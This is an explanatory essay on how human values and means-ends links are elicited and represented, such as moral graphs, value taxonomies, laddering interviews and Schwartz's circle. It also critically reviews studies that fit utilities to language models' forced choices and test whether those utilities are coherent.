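Some diagrams of values deliberately leave out means. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate enough for the two to reconnect. Only the intimacy counts as a value under this definition, because being open is just a practical requirement.

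Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with a question someone might ask a language model, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about having an abortion. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good answer should pay attention to, then turns the reply into a "values card", a description specific enough to judge an answer by. A participant who might otherwise have said "freedom" could end up with a card about helping the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy, and one who might have said "tradition" could get a card about helping her find people with more life experience.

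Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser to follow in that situation. The moral graph stores each judgement as a context and two cards, with a link from one card to the one people consider wiser. A model could use the links to choose which value should guide its answer.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three questions chosen to be divisive. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, although the researchers had not decided in advance who was an expert. For the abortion question, these included values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves.

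The high figures are evidence that people accept the process. They don't show that participants would endorse the answers of a model trained on the graph, since Klingefjord and colleagues left training for future work. They also don't show that participants had no instrumental reasons. Suppose someone judges that involving an older relative is wiser than leaving the girl to decide alone. They may respect the wisdom of older people for its own sake, or they may simply expect the relative to help her avoid a decision she would regret. If the relative turned out to be cruel, only the second reason would clearly no longer hold, but the graph would contain the same link in either case.

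### Links that define or compare

In *A Computational Framework of Human Values for Ethical AI* (2023), Nardine Osman and Mark d'Inverno propose a value taxonomy with general concepts at the top, more specific ones below them, and properties that a program can check at the bottom. In an invented example, a taxonomy for a shared allotment might place "fair use of water" under "fairness", and "nobody takes more than a tenth of the supply" under "fair use of water".

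The links record what a value amounts to in a particular setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that a high utility for "helpful" leaves out what counts as help, and the links could supply some of that information. But as this group understands fair use, keeping to a tenth of the water is itself fair use, rather than a cause of it. A gardener might also want fair use only because it prevents arguments, and the taxonomy would have no place for that reason.

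The psychologist Shalom Schwartz used surveys from many countries to arrange ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power is next to achievement, for example, and both are across from benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of other people. If someone attaches unusual importance to security, a system can use the circle to predict that conformity probably matters to them too and that novelty matters less.

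This guess is based on which values tend to go together, not on which value serves which. A person's means-ends links can even connect values on opposite sides of the circle. Someone may work for promotion only to support their parents, which makes achievement a means to benevolence. A system relying on the circle would predict a conflict between the two. If it then advised this person to care less about their career, it would undermine the end that the career serves.

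### What a link means in each scheme

The table compares these schemes and also includes the CP-nets of Boutilier and colleagues. The last column shows whether a system that knows someone wants a means could use the links to find out what the person wants it for.

| Scheme | What a link between A and B means | Can a system infer the end from the means? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of fundamental objectives | A is part of B | No |
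| Means-ends network | A helps to bring about B | Yes |
| One person's ladder | The person says they want A because of B | Yes, if the stated reason is the real one |
| Combined laddering map | Many people connect A with B | Only as a guess about an individual |
| Ends-means map | The person believes that A, or its absence, promotes B | Yes, unless the procedure removed the link |
| Moral graph | People consider B wiser than A in this context | No |
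| Value taxonomy | B is a more specific form of A | No |
| Schwartz's circle | A and B tend to be compatible, or to conflict | No |
| CP-net | The level of A changes which level of B the person prefers | No |

Even where the answer is yes, the links only name an end, without the probabilities that de Font-Reaulx's network for Miriam would need. An assistant could tell from the runner's ladder that she wants thick soles for the sake of her friendships, but not whether the soles are worth an extra £80 to her. It would need to know how much she thinks they reduce her pain, and how likely she would be to leave the club without them.

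### What interviews cannot show

People can give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. A laddering interview may encourage such answers, because the interviewer asks for another reason after every reply, and saying "I don't know" can feel like a failure.

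The business students' answers had a similar weakness. Bond and colleagues relied on the students to say which items on the master list they had already written down, and some matched items too loosely. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues think such matches made the students' own lists look more complete than they were. An analyst who built a network from these matches would also have confused enjoyment, which is plausibly an end, with contacts, which are usually a means.

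Other people may know their reasons but hide them deliberately because, according to the summary of Keeney's book, many objectives are counterproductive to discuss in public. For example, a manager who backs a project to get promoted will probably give the interviewer a ladder of reasons that ends in the good of the company.

The interview may also change the values it is meant to record. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left with a clearer idea of what was important to them than when they started. They may have discovered values they already held or formed new ones during the conversation. The same doubt applies to the objectives that students recognized on a master list. For a system meant to serve the person from now on, a newly formed value may be just as good a guide if it lasts. Asking again some weeks later would help show whether it does.

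A sincere and stable answer can still be wrong about the world. Someone who says they take vitamin C to avoid colds has reported a belief. That belief helps predict what they will buy, but it isn't evidence that vitamin C prevents colds. Tosunlu and colleagues checked their interviewees' accounts against published research on the conflict and found them consistent with it.

An interviewer can turn the unlocked-door test into a question, such as "Would you keep running if the club closed?" The runner's answer would be only a prediction about herself. If the club closed and she kept running alone every morning, she would have a reason for running that was missing from her ladder.

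## Tests on language models

Researchers can ask a language model to compare hundreds of outcomes, many times each, which few people would tolerate in a laddering interview. The answers are evidence about whether the model's own preferences have a means-ends structure, for example whether it values a key according to what the key opens. Whether the model can work out what a particular person wants a key for is a separate question. An assistant that cooks for Alice needs to know why she eats vegetables, whatever its own preferences are.

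In these studies, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome more often when asked, whether or not it wants anything.

### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. In each prompt, they presented two of these as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asking about each pair they selected 20 times, 10 in each order.

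They then fitted utilities to the choices. Their formula treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If both variances are 0.5, equal means give a probability of 0.5, and a mean that is higher by 1 gives about 0.84. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0 per cent of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random.

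### The instrumentality test

A good fit shows that one ranking explains a model's choices, but not which outcomes it values as means. To look for means, Mazeika and colleagues designed 20 small Markov processes, which are situations where each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. Each process has two starting states and two final states. The test has three steps:

1. Find the model's utilities for all four states.
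2. Search for the two rewards, one for each final state, that make the resulting state values match the four utilities as closely as possible.
3. Measure the mismatch that remains, which Mazeika and colleagues call the instrumentality loss.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the final states are getting a promotion and being passed over, and the starting states are working hard and doing the minimum. Working hard leads to promotion with probability 0.7, and doing the minimum leads to it with probability 0.2. The second column shows a model's utilities. The loss here is the average squared difference.

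| State | Model's utility | Best-fitting state value, realistic probabilities | Best-fitting state value, probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Passed over | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.62 |
| Working hard | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.38 |
| Doing the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.22 |
| Loss | | 0 | 0.40 |

With the realistic probabilities, rewards of 1 and −1 give hard work a state value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, which equals the model's utility for it. The last column swaps the probabilities, so that hard work makes promotion less likely. No pair of rewards can then match all four utilities.

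Mazeika and colleagues found that the loss fell substantially as models got larger, though they plotted the losses without listing them in the text. As a control, they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion, and the loss stayed high. They concluded that larger models treat intermediate states in a way consistent with valuing them as means. The listed models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current models.

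### What a low loss can show

A low loss shows that a model's utilities are consistent with valuing the starting states for what they lead to, but not that the model calculated them that way. A program that gives 1 to anything that sounds good and −1 to anything that sounds bad, with no information about what leads to what, produces the same contrast that Mazeika and colleagues found. It gives 1 to "promoted" and "working hard" and −1 to the other two states, and its loss is 0.10 with the realistic probabilities and 0.90 with the swapped ones. Their control rules out the possibility that two adjustable rewards can fit any four numbers, but not the possibility that the model picked up people's approval of hard work and of promotion separately.

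Changing the consequences in the prompt would be more informative. If the prompt added that the company promotes people only by length of service, a model that valued hard work as a means to promotion should rate it no higher than doing the minimum. The program that rates things by how they sound would still give hard work a rating 2 points higher.

The loss also does not measure whether the model's ends match anyone's. If the sign of every utility in the table were reversed, the loss would still be 0, but the model would assign higher utility to being passed over and rate doing the minimum as the better way to achieve it.

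Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on some models. These are simple formulas for predicting an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on small models but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities on larger ones. The larger models therefore contain information about how they will rank an outcome. But separate utilities for hard work and promotion don't show that a model represents hard work as a means to promotion.

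Another of their experiments gives better evidence that models combine utilities with beliefs. The utility models assigned to "a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities they assigned to individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chances, although the prompt gave no probabilities. The match was closer in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. However, a particular Democrat's victory is one way for a Democrat to win, not an effect of a Democratic win. The result fits Jeffrey's averaging formula, which applies whether or not one outcome is a means to another.

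### Order, wording and the missing "it depends"

Forced choices can measure habits of answering as well as preferences. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a tie, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

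The car example supports their reply because the habit appeared only where the options were close in value. The improvement in fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would also improve the fit if the preference for a letter were a bias unrelated to indifference.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with questions that they had translated into six other languages, rephrased, given typing errors or different option labels, or placed after long passages of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, which suggests that the overall ranking is stable. But a correlation over many outcomes can stay high while the utilities of a few shift, and the instrumentality test depends on the exact distances between the utilities of only four outcomes.

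Another difficulty is that the prompt asks models to compare observations, so an answer may express how welcome a piece of news is. Something can be good news without causing anything good, as with the useless vaccine whose recipients also wash their hands. Suppose hard work had no effect on promotion but was more common among people managers already favoured. The probability of promotion given hard work could still be 0.7, and the test would give the same loss, so it cannot distinguish a means to promotion from a sign of it.

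Forcing a choice also prevents a model from answering "it depends", which is often the right answer about a means. For example, whether a key is worth more than an umbrella depends on whether there is a door to open. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the method of questioning affects measured preferences, let models answer "equal" or "depends" in moral dilemmas with two possible actions. It excluded those answers from its ranking of the models' values and reported their frequency separately. A researcher could use the same format to find which outcomes a model rates only once it knows the circumstances.

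### Newer models and a stricter test

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting of utilities with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus, on four subjects (religion, animals, countries and policy). Across the 28 combinations of model and subject, the utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-back choices, with a minimum of 88.9 per cent. But the study also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. This gap matters for means in particular, because an agent that values a key for opening a door should pick up the key when it needs to get in.

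Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when the outcomes change slightly. They built 100 "ladders" from outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' collection. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, each with more of what makes it desirable than the version below. In an invented example, the lowest rung could be a slight slowing of a species' decline and the highest its full recovery. The researchers had models choose between every rung and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. For a given ladder and unrelated outcome, a model passes if it never picks a higher rung less often than a lower one.

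When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, models picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time. But they passed the stricter test only 59.5 per cent of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and settings. The table gives some of the pass rates without and with reasoning, meaning intermediate steps before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
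| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had claimed, because the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models but not GLM-4.5-Hybrid. With reasoning on, pass rates varied by subject, averaging 89 per cent for life and species but only 39 per cent for personal freedom.

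The test is harsh in that a single answer out of 20 can make a model fail, and most of the curves did rise overall. It is also lenient, because a model that gives the same answer on every rung passes. Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the changes. The result is still a reason for caution about the instrumentality test, which requires more than the right order. In the promotion example, the value of hard work has to be exactly 70 per cent of the way from the value of being passed over to the value of being promoted.

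One possible explanation is that a model has several rankings and uses different ones in different contexts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several underlying rankings. Its tests label each pair of items with two random letters to reduce the influence of labels, and present every question in several wordings and with the items in both orders. If a model switches between rankings, a single set of utilities would blend them, and the utility of a means might come from one ranking and the utility of its end from another.

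### Causal graphs of answers about values

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked directly for connections between values in two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They gave the models a questionnaire with more than 20 questions on each of 17 values, such as resilience and breadth of interest. They scored agreement with a value as 1, disagreement as −1, and an unsure answer as 0.

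To make the answers vary, the researchers asked the models to play 100 invented people with different jobs and personalities, and also questioned them without a role. They combined each of these 101 conditions with 25 changes to a model's internal activity. Each change used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into features, to strengthen one feature a hundredfold. This gave 2,525 sets of scores per model.

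The Peter-Clark algorithm, a standard procedure, turned the scores into a graph. It starts with a line between every pair of values and removes the line if the two values' scores are unrelated once certain other scores are held fixed. It then gives the remaining lines a direction where the data allow. Kang and colleagues compared the result with a reference graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory of human values.

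The researchers tested both graphs on 25 new roles and on questions they had set aside. If a graph was right, a role or strengthened feature that changed one value should also have changed the values downstream of it more often than the rest.

| Model and what changed | Learned graph: downstream values that changed | Learned graph: other values that changed | Reference graph: downstream values that changed | Reference graph: other values that changed |
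|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, feature | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, feature | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The learned graphs predicted the changes better, though in one case the difference between downstream and other values was only 6 points. The values that the reference graph marked as downstream changed less often than the others, the opposite of what it predicted. Kang and colleagues infer that the models' values have a different structure from people's. But the reference graph is one model's interpretation of a theory, and they would need people's answers to the same questionnaire to compare the two structures properly.

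An arrow in these graphs means that changing one score tends to change another, which is not the same as valuing one thing for the sake of another. A role such as "energy manager" could raise a model's scores for both achievement and caution because the two go together in descriptions of managers. If an arrow did reflect a means-ends link, it would probably run from the end to the means. Someone who comes to care more about health will usually care more about exercise too, but need not care more about health after developing a taste for exercise. De Font-Reaulx's arrows for Miriam run the other way, from the vaccine to avoiding flu, because they represent what causes what.

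Correlations between values contain even less information about which value is a means to the other. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' values form a circle like Schwartz's, with social responsibility next to rule-following and risk-taking opposite it.

### Whether a model can tell what a person wants something for

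De Font-Reaulx argues that a system could infer Miriam's ends from her means, but he doesn't test this. In the closest experiments, language models perform an easier task.

Zhang and colleagues had a language model score how well ValuePlanner's actions served its values. They gave the model the values, so it only had to recognize actions that served them. To find out why Miriam wants a vaccine, it would have to start from the action and choose among possible ends. The language model that inferred the character's ranking of values from its actions had a task closer to this, but it ranked seven values from a fixed list and did not have to infer the character's beliefs.

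Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as each of more than 30 political figures or party averages, and fitted utilities to its choices among 150 US policies. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. These figures compare the simulations with each other, not with the politicians' own answers. They also don't show the reasons for the choices, since two politicians may support the same policy for different ends.

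Researchers could test whether a language model represents the link between a means and its end by changing the beliefs of a person it simulates. They could ask the model to answer as someone who expects a gun ban to reduce crime, and then as the same person after coming to expect the opposite. If the model represents the link, the utility it assigns to the ban should fall while the utility it assigns to less crime stays the same. To check the model against real people, the researchers could ask participants about their beliefs and ends, give the model only some of the participants' choices, and see whether it predicts how each person responds to new facts.

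An assistant that passes such a test might still not act on what it can infer. It might correctly say that Alice eats vegetables for her health and still keep serving them if its training rewarded that choice. Researchers would therefore also have to test what the assistant cooks.
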